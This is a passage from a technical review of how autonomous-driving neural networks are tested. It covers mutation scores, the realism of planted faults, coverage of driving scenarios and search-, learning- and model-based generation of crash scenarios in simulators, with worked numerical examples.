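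Some evidence suggests that mutation scores track test quality better than coverage does. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2020 comparison by Jahangirova and Tonella found mutation operators more sensitive to the share of errors in a test set than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy. Humbatova's team found the mutation tool DeepCrime more sensitive to changes in test quality than DeepMutation++, which alters the weights or units of a trained network without retraining it.

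The drawback is how much training this requires. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, used DeepCrime on 86 small projects and got a median of 153 mutants per project. For a project with that many mutants, training each mutant and the original 20 times would take 3,080 training runs. At an hour each, one machine would need about 128 days, and a developer would have to start again after changing the network or its data. Ahmed's team cite comparisons in which tools that alter already trained networks were about 61 and 150 times faster.

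Most of this work concerns networks that sort inputs into classes. For a steering network, a tester has to decide how large a change in the angle counts as a difference. An object detector can go wrong on several objects in one image. *UAMTERS* (2026) adapts mutation scores to detectors in robots by treating missing objects and "ghost" objects separately. Under its rule, a test set kills a mutant if at least one image shows a statistically significant difference over repeated runs. With thousands of images, a tester would have to guard against one crossing the threshold by chance.

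### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A high mutation score is reassuring only if tests that detect planted faults also detect real ones. Ahmed's team examined this using 86 real faults that had corrected versions. They trained the faulty and corrected versions five times each, made mutants from the corrected version, and recorded how often each test input exposed each fault. An input exposes a fault if the corrected network classifies it correctly and the faulty one does not.

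If an input exposes a mutant in three of five trainings, its killing probability for that mutant is 0.6. The team compared the killing probabilities for a mutant, M(t), with those for the real fault, F(t), in two ways:

Coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)

Similarity = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Both sums run over all the test inputs t. Suppose three images have killing probabilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 for the mutant and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for the real fault. The coupling strength is 1.2/1.4, or 0.86, because the images that expose the mutant mostly expose the real fault too. The similarity is lower, at 1.2/2.0, or 0.6, because the third image sometimes exposes the real fault but never the mutant.

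DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. The team compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++ at its default settings and at increasingly aggressive ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The effect sizes, where 0.5 counts as large, were 0.76 and 0.47 respectively for coupling, and 0.85 and 0.62 for similarity.

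DeepCrime's mutants were more realistic than the other tool's, but they still differed considerably from real faults. Even its best operators had a median coupling of about 0.6. The median similarity for its operators was between 0.15 and 0.25, so largely different inputs exposed a typical mutant and the real fault it stood in for. The comparison may also favour DeepCrime, because the team counted ties as wins for it and at least some of the real faults came from the same kinds of source as its operators, GitHub and Stack Overflow. The two tools also discard unsuitable mutants by different rules.

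The real faults are an unusual sample. Ahmed's team started with 221 from four public collections and kept those that they could run, that did not simply crash the program and that involved classification. The last condition excluded any network that outputs a steering angle. The most common faults concerned training settings (34) and activation functions (33), while 20 concerned the quality of the training data. One project had only 13 training examples. A carmaker may worry more about a correctly programmed network trained on too few pictures of people in wheelchairs.

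Few reported faults are usable for such research. In one collection effort cited by Ahmed's team, only 3.48% of relevant GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts could be reproduced. Even faults selected for published benchmarks often cannot be reproduced. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) could reproduce only 52% of the faults they examined.

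### Measuring the variety of the inputs

A tester can measure how much the test inputs differ from one another without looking inside the network. This black-box measurement stays valid when developers retrain the network.

One simple measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of inputs, but a set with duplicates can score higher than one without. Suppose the only feature is brightness, on a scale from 0 to 10. Four images at 0, 0, 10 and 10 have an average distance of 6.7, while four evenly spaced from 0 to 10 average 5.6. For photographs, the tester must also choose which features to compare, since two pictures of the same empty road at noon and at dusk differ in almost every pixel.

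CureFuzz, a tool that He, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, measures novelty over a whole simulated run. It uses two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first one's output for every situation that occurs during testing. For a situation s, the novelty is

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

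where T is the fixed network's output and P is the prediction. If the car has waited behind many stopped vans, the second network has had plenty of practice and E is small. A situation unlike any before gives a large error. CureFuzz averages E over the run and favours novel scenarios when it chooses which ones to alter next.

He et al. tested CureFuzz on four tasks, including driving, and report that it found more faults and more distinct kinds of crash than the best earlier method. After they used those crashes to repair the systems, a second run found 73% fewer faults. The results are encouraging for using novelty to guide testing, but CureFuzz also favours scenarios that seem likely to end in a crash, so novelty may not account for all of the improvement. The results also do not provide a percentage that developers could use to decide when to stop testing.

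Input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed in 2023, measures how many combinations of feature values the tests contain. It gets the features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from them. Each number is a feature. With three features, each divided into four ranges, there are three pairs of features and 16 combinations for each pair, or 48 in total. One image covers three of them, one for each pair.

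According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection and complements the neuron-based criteria. Dola's team also compared it with mutation testing. Guo and colleagues report that the team found mutation operators often don't reflect the variety of features in a test set. A test set could therefore kill most mutants even if it covers only a narrow range of scenes.

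However, the percentage depends on what the autoencoder has learned. If its training images contain no snow, the 48 combinations may not represent snowy roads, and the tests could reach 100% coverage without including one. The features also may not match anything a person would name, so a developer with 80% coverage may be unable to tell whether the missing combinations include a cyclist at night.

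## Coverage of driving situations

A developer can also measure how much of the ODD the tests have exercised. This is measured as the share of listed driving situations that the tests include, so someone has to draw up the list first. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), Feng Guo, a data scientist at the university's transportation institute, calls the choice of scenarios one of the key questions in testing automated cars.

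### From a sentence to a test

Safety experts discuss hazards in words, engineers write requirements as ranges of values, and simulators need exact numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail. The table shows a car cutting in on a motorway at each level.

| Level | The cut-in | Purpose |
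|---|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car | Discussing hazards |
| Logical | Automated car at 80–120 km/h, other car at 60–110 km/h, gap of 5–50 m when the other car crosses the line, lane change lasting 2–6 s | Writing technical requirements |
| Concrete | 108 km/h, 90 km/h, 20 m, 3 s | Running a test |

A concrete scenario becomes a test case when the tester adds a pass/fail rule, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. For the cut-in, the rule might be that the gap must never fall below 5 metres.

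*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete". A concrete scenario can fix a few attributes, as in the table, or the whole trajectory of each vehicle. If it fixes only the attributes, the other car could either drift or swerve across the line in the same 3 seconds. In closed-loop testing, nobody can fix the automated car's own trajectory in advance, because the test is meant to reveal it.

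Coverage depends on whether the tester counts functional, logical or concrete scenarios. If "cut-in" is the only entry on a list of functional scenarios, one run of the cut-in gives 100% coverage of that list, even though the logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) similarly points out that many different situations can occur within one scenario.

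### Combining parameter values

A tester can turn ranges into a finite number of tests by choosing a few values from each range and combining them. Suppose the cut-in has eight parameters: the speeds of the two vehicles, the gap, the duration of the lane change, the curvature of the road, the weather, the light, and the type of vehicle cutting in. With four values each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. At a minute per simulation, running every combination for this one functional scenario would take about 45 days on one machine.

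Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each parameter occur at least once with every value of each other parameter. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 448 combinations to cover. One run covers 28 of them, so at least 448 / 28 = 16 runs are necessary. The actual number is somewhat higher, because with more than five four-valued parameters some combinations have to be repeated.

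Cutting 65,536 runs to a couple of dozen greatly reduces the testing needed, but it can miss faults that need three conditions at once. Suppose the car overlooks a motorcycle that cuts in at night in the rain. The tests may include a motorcycle at night, a motorcycle in the rain and a rainy night, all in separate runs, and never trigger the fault. The eight parameters have 3,584 three-way combinations. Sixteen runs can cover at most a quarter of them, and covering them all takes at least 64.

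Pairwise testing also does not vary timing unless timing is one of the parameters, even though a car that cuts in and then brakes poses a different problem from one that brakes and then cuts in. If the four gaps are 5, 20, 35 and 50 metres, even running all 65,536 combinations will miss a fault that appears only between 10 and 12 metres.

Menzel and colleagues say that choosing values this way is systematic but does not show what level of coverage would be meaningful. One alternative is GUARD, which *SCOUT* (2025) describes as partitioning the parameter space without first cutting it into fixed steps. GUARD uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict results for untried values and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A tester could use such a model to estimate the gap at which a safe cut-in becomes a crash.

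### Situation coverage

Testing every requirement and every software component can still miss a situation that nobody designed for. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) gives the example of a courier robot that meets two people with a sheet of glass between them. The robot detects the people, mistakes the glass for empty space and tries to drive through it. If no component deals with glass, a tester who works through the components has no reason to include glass in a test.

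Situation coverage counts the circumstances in which the vehicle has driven. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a test generator that records how often it has produced each situation and uses those counts to choose the next batch. It favours situations that have not yet occurred, and once all have occurred, it tries to produce each about equally often.

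Three junction layouts, three directions of approach for another vehicle and two kinds of weather give 18 situations. A systematic generator can cover them in 18 runs. A generator that chose at random would cover about 64% of them in 18 runs, on average, and would take about 63 runs to cover them all. The systematic generator's advantage is only that it reaches coverage in fewer runs. Proma and Alexander call situation coverage promising and say that it needs more empirical research.

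In the 2021 framework, a "situation" is the starting configuration of a simulation. Two runs that start the same way but develop differently therefore count as the same situation. Other researchers use the word differently. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a literature review, found that the terminology was not standardised and called for more rigorous evaluation.

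### What the car could reach

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) uses what the car senses and where it could physically go, instead of a hand-written list. It describes only the surroundings that the car could reach soon, because objects farther away are less relevant to what the car does next.

For example, suppose a tester considers only what a car can reach in two seconds, and a van is standing 40 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second the car covers 20 metres in that time, so the scene counts as an empty road. At 30 metres per second it covers 60 metres, so the van counts. In a simplified version of the method, the tester measures the free distance in three directions, caps each at the distance the car can reach and rounds it to the nearest 10 metres. Coverage rises with each new list of distances. The slow car gets (20, 20, 20) with or without the van, while the fast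 car gets (60, 60, 60) on an empty road and (60, 40, 60) behind the van.

Hildebrandt and colleagues tried this on two driving systems in two simulators and report a high positive correlation between PhysCov and the number of crashes found. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, report a strong correlation between their TISA metrics and the number of bugs found in simulation. Their method also places the tests on a two-dimensional map, where a tester can look for empty areas.

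These results are more encouraging than most of those for neuron-based criteria, and they concern whole driving systems instead of single images. As with those criteria, though, a correlation is convincing only if the test sets being compared are the same size. A list of distances also leaves out much of what is on the road. It does not distinguish a pedestrian from a post at the same distance, and it does not include the colour of the traffic light.

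### Scene graphs

A scene graph records that kind of information. Its nodes are the objects in a scene and its edges are the spatial relations between them, as *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) explains. Just before the cut-in, the graph might show that the automated car is in the right lane and that another car is in the left lane, ahead and to the side.

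*S3C* (2024) introduced a coverage criterion based on such graphs, and Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the procedure:

1. A program turns each image, or other sensor reading, into a scene graph.
2. A second step removes details that the tester considers irrelevant, such as which particular car is in the lane.
3. The tool puts identical graphs into one class.
4. Coverage is the number of classes in the data divided by the number of possible classes.

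The last number can be enormous, so the tester can count only the situations in which a given rule applies. Suppose a rule concerns cars in the next lane to the left, and the tester divides distance into near, middle and far. Each distance either has a car or does not, which gives 2³ = 8 arrangements, or 7 without the empty lane. If the data contain only "near", "far" and "near and far", coverage is 3/7, or 43%. A developer can see which arrangements are missing from the data, which is hard to do with neuron coverage.

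Traffic law is one source of such rules. Toledo judged 114 of 207 sections of Virginia's driving code applicable to automated cars, and found that scene graphs combined with temporal logic could fully express 87 of them. Of the remaining 27, four are too vague, such as the ban on reckless driving, and 15 require tracking a particular vehicle over time, for instance to tell which car reached a junction first.

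To test whether the classes are related to failures, Toledo recorded a simulated car in four CARLA towns, both with no traffic and with as much as each town could hold. The car never changed lanes, and images from junctions were excluded. Of the remaining 46,006 images, 80% were used to train a steering network and 20% to test it. A test image counted as a failure if the network's steering differed from that of CARLA's autopilot by more than 5°, as it did for 362 images.

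Toledo then asked how many failures came from scenes absent from the training data. He left out failures in any class that already contained a failure during training and called the rest novel.

| What defines a class | Number of classes | Novel failures in classes absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 305 | 2.9% |
| Objects and their relations | 8,821 | 47% |
| Objects, lanes and relations | 9,532 | 38% |
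| Objects and detailed road structure | 22,987 | 63% |
| PhysCov, default setting | 235 | 0.5% |
| PhysCov, finer setting | Similar to the scene graphs | 35% |

A method that put every image in its own class would score 100%, so a higher percentage is not automatically better. Toledo therefore compared the methods with random grouping, and the versions with spatial information did better than chance. A person would struggle to interpret the most detailed version's graphs, which typically have 131 nodes and 264 edges, compared with 16 and 47 for the version with objects, lanes and relations.

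The advantage over PhysCov is less clear than it looks in the table. The version with objects, lanes and relations put 101 failures in classes absent from training, out of 263 novel ones. The finer PhysCov put 119 there, out of 343. As a share of all 362 failures, that is 28% for the scene graphs and 33% for PhysCov. Elbaum worked on both methods, so the comparison is not between rival laboratories.

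A rough calculation from the same figures gives better evidence that unfamiliar scenes matter. In the version with 9,532 classes, 6,450 images were the only member of their class. If the split between training and test images was random, about 14% of the test images were unfamiliar because they were alone in their class, and small classes that fell entirely into the test set could raise the share to 17% at most. Since 28% of the failures came from unfamiliar scenes, the network failed on roughly 7% of unfamiliar scenes and 3% of familiar ones. The difference is useful, although most failures still occurred in the kinds of scenes the network had trained on.

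The experiment was offline and used one small network and perfect scene graphs from the simulator. With real cameras, any object that the graph-making program misses is also missing from the coverage figure. A single image can show a car beside or ahead of another, but not a cut-in. Toledo's extension puts two moments in the same class only if the preceding frames also match. This captures movement but creates so many more classes that many sequences may occur only once.

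### Categories from recorded traffic

Developers can build the list from recordings of real traffic. *STARS* (Schallau, Mäckel and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets a developer specify features of the surroundings and measures which scenarios the tests have covered. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graphs of traffic scenes and applies them to both the CARLA simulator and Argoverse 2.0, a collection of recorded traffic. Comparing the two kinds of data can reveal situations that occur on the road but not in the simulator.

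When measuring coverage from recordings, a tester has to decide whether to count all categories equally or weight them by how often they occur. In Toledo's simulated drives, a quarter of the images showed an empty single-lane road. The ten largest classes held 53% of the images but made up 0.1% of the classes, so tests drawn only from those ten would miss almost all of the variety in the driving. The frequency-weighted figure better reflects an ordinary day's driving, while the unweighted one is more sensitive to gaps among rare situations.

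The frequencies also help testers choose plausible combinations of parameters. SAFR-AV, a 2023 method by Pathrudkar and others, finds recorded examples of a manoeuvre such as a lane change and learns how its parameters vary together. It can then generate plausible variations, whereas a pairwise table would include unrealistic combinations such as a motorway speed on a hairpin bend. Song and colleagues presented the method to practitioners at a carmaker, who found it highly relevant but said the number of parameters and the complicated dependence between them were difficulties.

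That was the only study on completeness for end-to-end systems that the team found among 159 distinct search results, although the practitioners had ranked the problem among their two most pressing. The review leaves open what level of coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it and how it relates to safety. Companies already use scenario coverage as one of their measures, according to interviews reported in *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

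Criteria based on the car's surroundings do not depend on how the software is built, so PhysCov and S3C apply as easily to tests of an end-to-end system as to tests of a chain of modules. Parameter coverage, another method that *SCOUT* describes, measures whether the tests exercise the variables that matter to the system's decisions, but an engineer may not be able to name any such variables in an end-to-end network.

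### Situations nobody has recorded yet

Most driving consists of a few common situations, followed by a long tail of rare ones. A developer can estimate how much of the tail is still missing by counting the categories that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a fleet assigns each mile to a category. The chance that the next mile brings a new one is approximately

P(new) ≈ n₁ / n

where n is the number of miles and n₁ is the number of categories seen once. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The reasoning is easy to follow: take out any one mile and ask whether its category occurs anywhere else in the data. If it doesn't, that mile would have been a surprise, and exactly n₁ of the n miles are like that.

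If 60 categories have occurred once in 100,000 miles, the estimate is 0.06% per mile, or about one new category every 1,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would at first have about 120 encounters with new categories daily.

For Toledo's version with 9,532 classes, the estimate is 6,450 / 46,006, or 14%. It estimates the chance of a surprise in the next image from the same simulated towns, not on a real road. The formula also assumes independent observations, but images taken a fifth of a second apart are far from independent.

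When no category has occurred only once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths gives a more cautious figure. If a developer finalizes the list of categories and then drives n miles without encountering a new one, the chance of a new category per mile is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n. After 100,000 such miles, the upper limit is about one new category every 33,000 miles. As with deaths, the result holds only for the same mix of roads and conditions, so expanding to a snowy city would require a new estimate.

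None of this measures how dangerous the missing categories are, and they could be anything from a car with a roof box to a child on a sledge. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the categories. Merging them makes new categories rarer but doesn't make the car safer.

Measuring coverage against a list can miss situations that the list leaves out. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) acknowledges this problem in its own coverage measure, which takes the limits of each feature from the smallest and largest values in the test set. If no test goes faster than 60 km/h, the measure doesn't count higher speeds as untested. The paper suggests taking the limits from the operational design domain (ODD) instead, which would reveal the missing speeds.

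Limits from the ODD do not help with a feature that nobody thought to include. If the scene graphs have no node for a sheet of glass, two people carrying one across the street fall into the same class as two people crossing with a gap between them. The tests can then cover every listed class, and the estimate of new categories can fall almost to zero, even if no test includes the glass.

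## Generating tests by search, learning and generative models

A coverage measure shows which listed situations the tests have missed. A tester who mainly wants to find failures can instead use a program that searches for them, choosing each simulation based on the result of the previous one. Song and colleagues found 16 papers on generating dangerous scenarios for end-to-end systems. Eight used some form of search, four used reinforcement learning, two used generative models and two made adversarial changes to the system's inputs.

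### How a search closes in on a crash

Take a car cutting in ahead of the automated car, with the lane change fixed at 3 seconds. Three numbers then describe a scenario: the speeds of the two cars and the gap when the other car crosses the line. The program also needs a fitness function, which scores how dangerous each run was. One choice is the smallest time to collision:

F(s) = min over t of gap(t) / closing speed(t)

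The score counts only the moments when the gap is shrinking, and a crash scores zero. Suppose the automated car starts braking 1 second after the other car crosses the line, and slows at 5 metres per second squared. The program simulates four random scenarios, A to D. It selects B and D, which have the lowest scores, and makes four new scenarios from them.

| Scenario | Origin | Automated car | Other car | Gap | Smallest time to collision |
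|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 108 km/h | 90 km/h | 20 m | 3.0 s |
| B | Random | 118 km/h | 82 km/h | 25 m | 1.4 s |
| C | Random | 90 km/h | 72 km/h | 35 m | 6.0 s |
| D | Random | 112 km/h | 94 km/h | 15 m | 2.0 s |
| E | Speeds from B, gap from D | 118 km/h | 82 km/h | 15 m | 0 (crash) |
| F | Speeds from D, gap from B | 112 km/h | 94 km/h | 25 m | 4.0 s |
| G | B with a smaller gap | 118 km/h | 82 km/h | 22 m | 0.9 s |
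| H | D with a faster automated car | 116 km/h | 94 km/h | 15 m | 1.5 s |

Crossover combines two parents, as in E and F, and mutation makes a small random change, as in G and H. The program keeps the four tests with the lowest scores (E, G, B and H) and repeats the cycle until its time runs out.

Crash E is a useful result because a car that reacted in half a second and braked at 8 metres per second squared would have avoided it with almost 4 metres to spare. But if the ranges allow it, the search will move on towards crashes that no driver could avoid, such as one where a car at 60 km/h cuts in 5 metres ahead of a car at 120 km/h and they collide 0.3 seconds later. Testers therefore have to restrict the ranges or penalise implausible scenarios, as CoCoMagic does.

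In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Their cut-in scenario had four parameters: the automated car's speed, the distance at which the cut-in began, its duration and the speed difference. Each generation had 15 scenarios, and a simulation counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds. In 2.5 hours, the search averaged 320 simulations and 129 failures.

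### Searching for several things at once

In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an emergency braking system from the company IEE. They called a scenario critical if the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the system's field of view, the system was more than 50% certain that it had detected a pedestrian, and the car still hit the pedestrian at over 30 km/h. They used a separate fitness function for each condition.

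Their search used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that compares scenarios without adding such scores together. It ranks one scenario above another only if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A collision at 50 km/h with 60% certainty and one at 40 km/h with 90% certainty can both be kept, because each is better on one score.

Ben Abdessalem's team added decision trees to steer the search. Every five generations, the program trained a tree on all the scenarios simulated so far. The tree divided the scenarios by conditions such as whether the pedestrian was moving faster than 7.2 km/h. The search then continued only in regions where more than half the scenarios were critical.

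The scenarios had nine variables, four for the road and weather and five for the starting conditions of the car and pedestrian. Each simulation took about 1.2 minutes. The team gave each method 24 hours and repeated the experiment 15 times. Across those runs, the search with trees found 731 distinct critical scenarios and plain NSGA-II found 411.

Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in just one road or weather setting, or by a clear margin in one of the other variables, so the 731 scenarios could come from a handful of weaknesses. Each tree had only one to three critical regions. One region covered scenarios with a bend of 15 to 40 metres in radius, a car going faster than about 36 km/h and a pedestrian crossing slowly.

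That description is more useful to an engineer than a list of crashes. On a bend, the pedestrian enters the camera's view late, and engineers at IEE said a camera with a wider view or a second camera might help. The trees also helped the team find a mistake in the testing. Early results did not show bends as dangerous, and the team traced this to an error in the system's time-to-collision output, which had caused some collisions to count as non-critical.

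However, part of the region is physically impossible. The allowed speeds went up to 90 km/h, and a car taking a bend with a 15-metre radius that fast would need a sideways acceleration of more than four times gravity. To simplify the motion, the team had assumed that the car and the pedestrian travel in straight lines.

### Replacing some of the simulations

Simulations take up most of the testing time, so a tester can train a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation that predicts a scenario's score from its parameters. The simulator then runs only when a prediction needs checking. SAMOTA, an earlier method by Ul Haq and others, combines surrogates with a search over many requirements.

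SimFusion uses a second, simpler simulator alongside the detailed one, instead of a surrogate. A classifier predicts whether the two simulators would give the same pass or fail result, and if they probably would, the scenario runs in the simpler one. Sorokin's team compared SimFusion with a surrogate-based method and with running every scenario in the detailed simulator, and checked all reported failures in the detailed simulator. They also clustered similar failures, using features such as the smallest distance and the car's top speed. The table shows the average number of failures over six runs, with the share of clusters found in brackets.

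| Scenario | Time per run | Detailed simulator only | With a surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, Autoware Mini | 3 hours | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Cut-in, Autoware Mini | 2.5 hours | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Motorway lane change, FrenetiX (a motion planner) | 6 hours | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

For the pedestrian crossing, the surrogate found more than twice as many failures but far fewer kinds of failure. A developer who chose between the first two methods by counting crashes would therefore learn about fewer kinds of failure.

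SimFusion did best on both measures, but the reason is not entirely clear. On the cut-in, it ran slightly fewer tests than the search that used only the detailed simulator (305 against 320), so saved time cannot explain its advantage there. It also needed 7.4 hours of paired simulations to train the classifier for Autoware Mini. Spreading that time over the six runs raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the surrogate's 99.

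The simple simulator can also miss failures. Of a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in it, 20% failed in the detailed simulator.

### The edge of failure

A tester may want to know where failures begin. DeepJanus, a tool that Riccio and Tonella (2020) describe in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, looks for pairs of very similar roads, one on which the car keeps its lane and one on which it doesn't. For each road it calculates

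eval = min over t of (w/2 − d(t))

where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre from the middle of the lane. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that drifts at most 1.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that drifts 2.2 metres scores −0.2. The search then uses two fitness functions for a pair of roads m₁ and m₂:

f₁ = distance from the nearest pair already found − k · distance(m₁, m₂)

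f₂ = eval(m₁) · eval(m₂) if this is positive, and −1 otherwise

It maximises f₁, which favours new pairs of similar roads, and minimises f₂. If the two roads score 0.5 and −0.2, the product of their scores is negative, so f₂ takes its best value, −1, and the boundary must lie between the roads. If they score 0.5 and 0.1, f₂ is the product, 0.05, and both roads are still on the same side of the boundary.

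Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a lane-keeping network in the BeamNG simulator at 15 miles per hour, one trained on a variety of roads and the other on a single wavy road. They then checked the roads where the networks failed against an American design guideline, which requires bends to have a radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at that speed.

The well-trained network failed on 142 roads, but only one of them met the guideline, by about 11 centimetres. The poorly trained network failed on 229 roads, of which 56 met it. A raw count of failures would have made the well-trained network look unreliable, even though almost all its failures were on roads that should not be built.

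The result is weaker evidence of how DeepJanus compares with other tools, since the driving experiment included no competing one. The well-trained network had also learned from automatically generated roads, which may have resembled the test roads. The score uses the position of the car's centre, so half the car can be over the line before a run counts as a failure.

*DeepHyperion*, by Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), spreads the search over a map instead. Each cell of the map stands for a combination of features that a person can understand, such as the number of turns and the radius of the tightest bend. The program repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, alters its road slightly and simulates the new one. If the new road belongs in an empty cell, the program stores it there. If the cell already has a road, the program keeps whichever of the two brings the car closer to leaving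 its lane.

Suppose the cell for "three turns, tightest bend 20 metres" holds a road with a score of 0.4. A new road in the same cell scores −0.1 and replaces it. Another new road has five turns and scores 1.2, which is quite safe, but the program keeps it because its cell was empty. An ordinary search would discard this road and lose the chance to alter it later into a different kind of failure.

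Human assessors helped choose the features by labelling example roads, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.58 to 0.66) with the measurements the tool used. Zohdinasab's team report that DeepHyperion reached parts of the map that existing generators ignored. But the map can only separate failures by the chosen features. If its axes describe only the shape of the road, failures caused by low sun would be scattered over all the cells.

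### Traffic that learns during the drive

In these searches, the program chooses the scenario before the run starts. If another car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate once a second, it can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences in ten seconds, even if nothing else changes. A program that uses reinforcement learning chooses one action at a time, observes how the automated car responds, and learns which actions lead to trouble.

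Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, built on Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state. After each action it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets how fast the program learns and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose braking in front of the automated car has a value of 0.2. The program brakes, receives a reward of 0.4, and reaches a state whose best action has a value of 1.0. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of braking rises to 0.75, so the program will be more likely to brake in that situation in later runs.

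Their method, MORLOT, tests several safety requirements at once, such as keeping a safe distance and obeying traffic lights. It favours changes that bring the car closer to breaking the unbroken requirement that is nearest to failing. Dividing the testing time equally among the requirements would waste some of it on any that the car never breaks.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested Transfuser, an end-to-end driving system that uses a camera and lidar, in the CARLA simulator, using more than 600 hours of computing time. They report that MORLOT found significantly more violations, with large effect sizes, than random search and two established methods that search for violations of many requirements at once.

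A program that earns rewards only for collisions can learn to make other road users drive or walk into the car. Song and colleagues' list includes a 2023 method called Suicidal Pedestrian. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to collision avoidance in aircraft, deals with this by looking for the most likely failure. Among the runs that end in a failure, the program tries to maximise

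Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

where p is the probability, in a model of normal traffic, of each action that the other road users take. Suppose one crash needs a single sudden stop with a probability of 0.001, and another needs three unusual moves with a probability of 0.05 each. The sums are −6.9 and −9.0, so the program prefers the first crash, which is eight times as likely. The result is only as plausible as the traffic model, and a likely crash may still be one that the automated car could not have prevented.

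### Diffusion and language models

Engineers train generative models on recorded traffic to produce plausible new traffic. For a diffusion model, they add random noise to recorded trajectories and teach a network to remove it. To generate new traffic, the program starts with noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, it can also adjust the trajectories to lower the time to collision. Weak adjustments produce mostly ordinary driving, while strong ones produce more crashes but make the traffic less like the recordings.

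Song's team reviewed 16 methods and classified two as generative, CADiffusion and SafeMVDrive, both from 2025. Driving in Corner Case, also from 2025, generates adversarial driving images from a real traffic scene and a prompt, but the team classified it under search.

Language models can help at an earlier stage by turning a sentence such as "a van cuts in on a wet motorway and then brakes" into parameter ranges or a script for a simulator. The tester still has to check that the script matches the sentence, then run the simulation to find out whether the car fails. Even if the description is plausible, the tester cannot tell from it how often the situation occurs.

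### Starting from near misses

A drive without a crash may contain a moment when a small change would have caused one. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, which looks for such moments in tests the car has already passed. It uses the recorded positions, speeds and turning rates to work out which vehicles and pedestrians came close to the automated car's path, or would have with a slightly different path. It ranks these moments by risk, cuts out a clip around each, changes the nearest road user and simulates the clip again.

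Foresee's developers tested it on two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in CARLA. Out of 120 routes, they kept those that each system completed without a violation, which left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. In the most successful set-up, they chose up to four moments per route, made 10-second clips and changed each clip in four ways. For comparison, they picked moments either at random or with SelfOracle, which flags camera images unlike those in its training data.

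| How the moments were chosen | Collisions, InterFuser | Collisions, Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |

These figures are averages over three repetitions. The forecasts clearly helped for InterFuser, but for Transfuser the difference from random choice was very small (an effect size of 0.11). Foresee found about 40% as many collisions as an exhaustive search, which made a clip around every second of InterFuser's drives and found 233. The exhaustive search, including a version with 6-second clips, took around 43 days of computing over three repetitions, while all the other experiments together took about 9 days.

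Some of the new traffic is questionable. One kind of change gives the nearest vehicle a random steering value from anywhere in the simulator's permitted range, up to full lock in either direction. Naziri and colleagues describe the results as realistic by design because they stay within the simulator's limits, but those limits cover what a car can do, which is much more than drivers normally do. A car that swerves at full lock into the next lane may cause a collision that reveals nothing about the automated car.

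### Beating random testing

Random testing is hard to beat when failures are common. If they occupy a share p of the parameter space, the chance that n random simulations find at least one is

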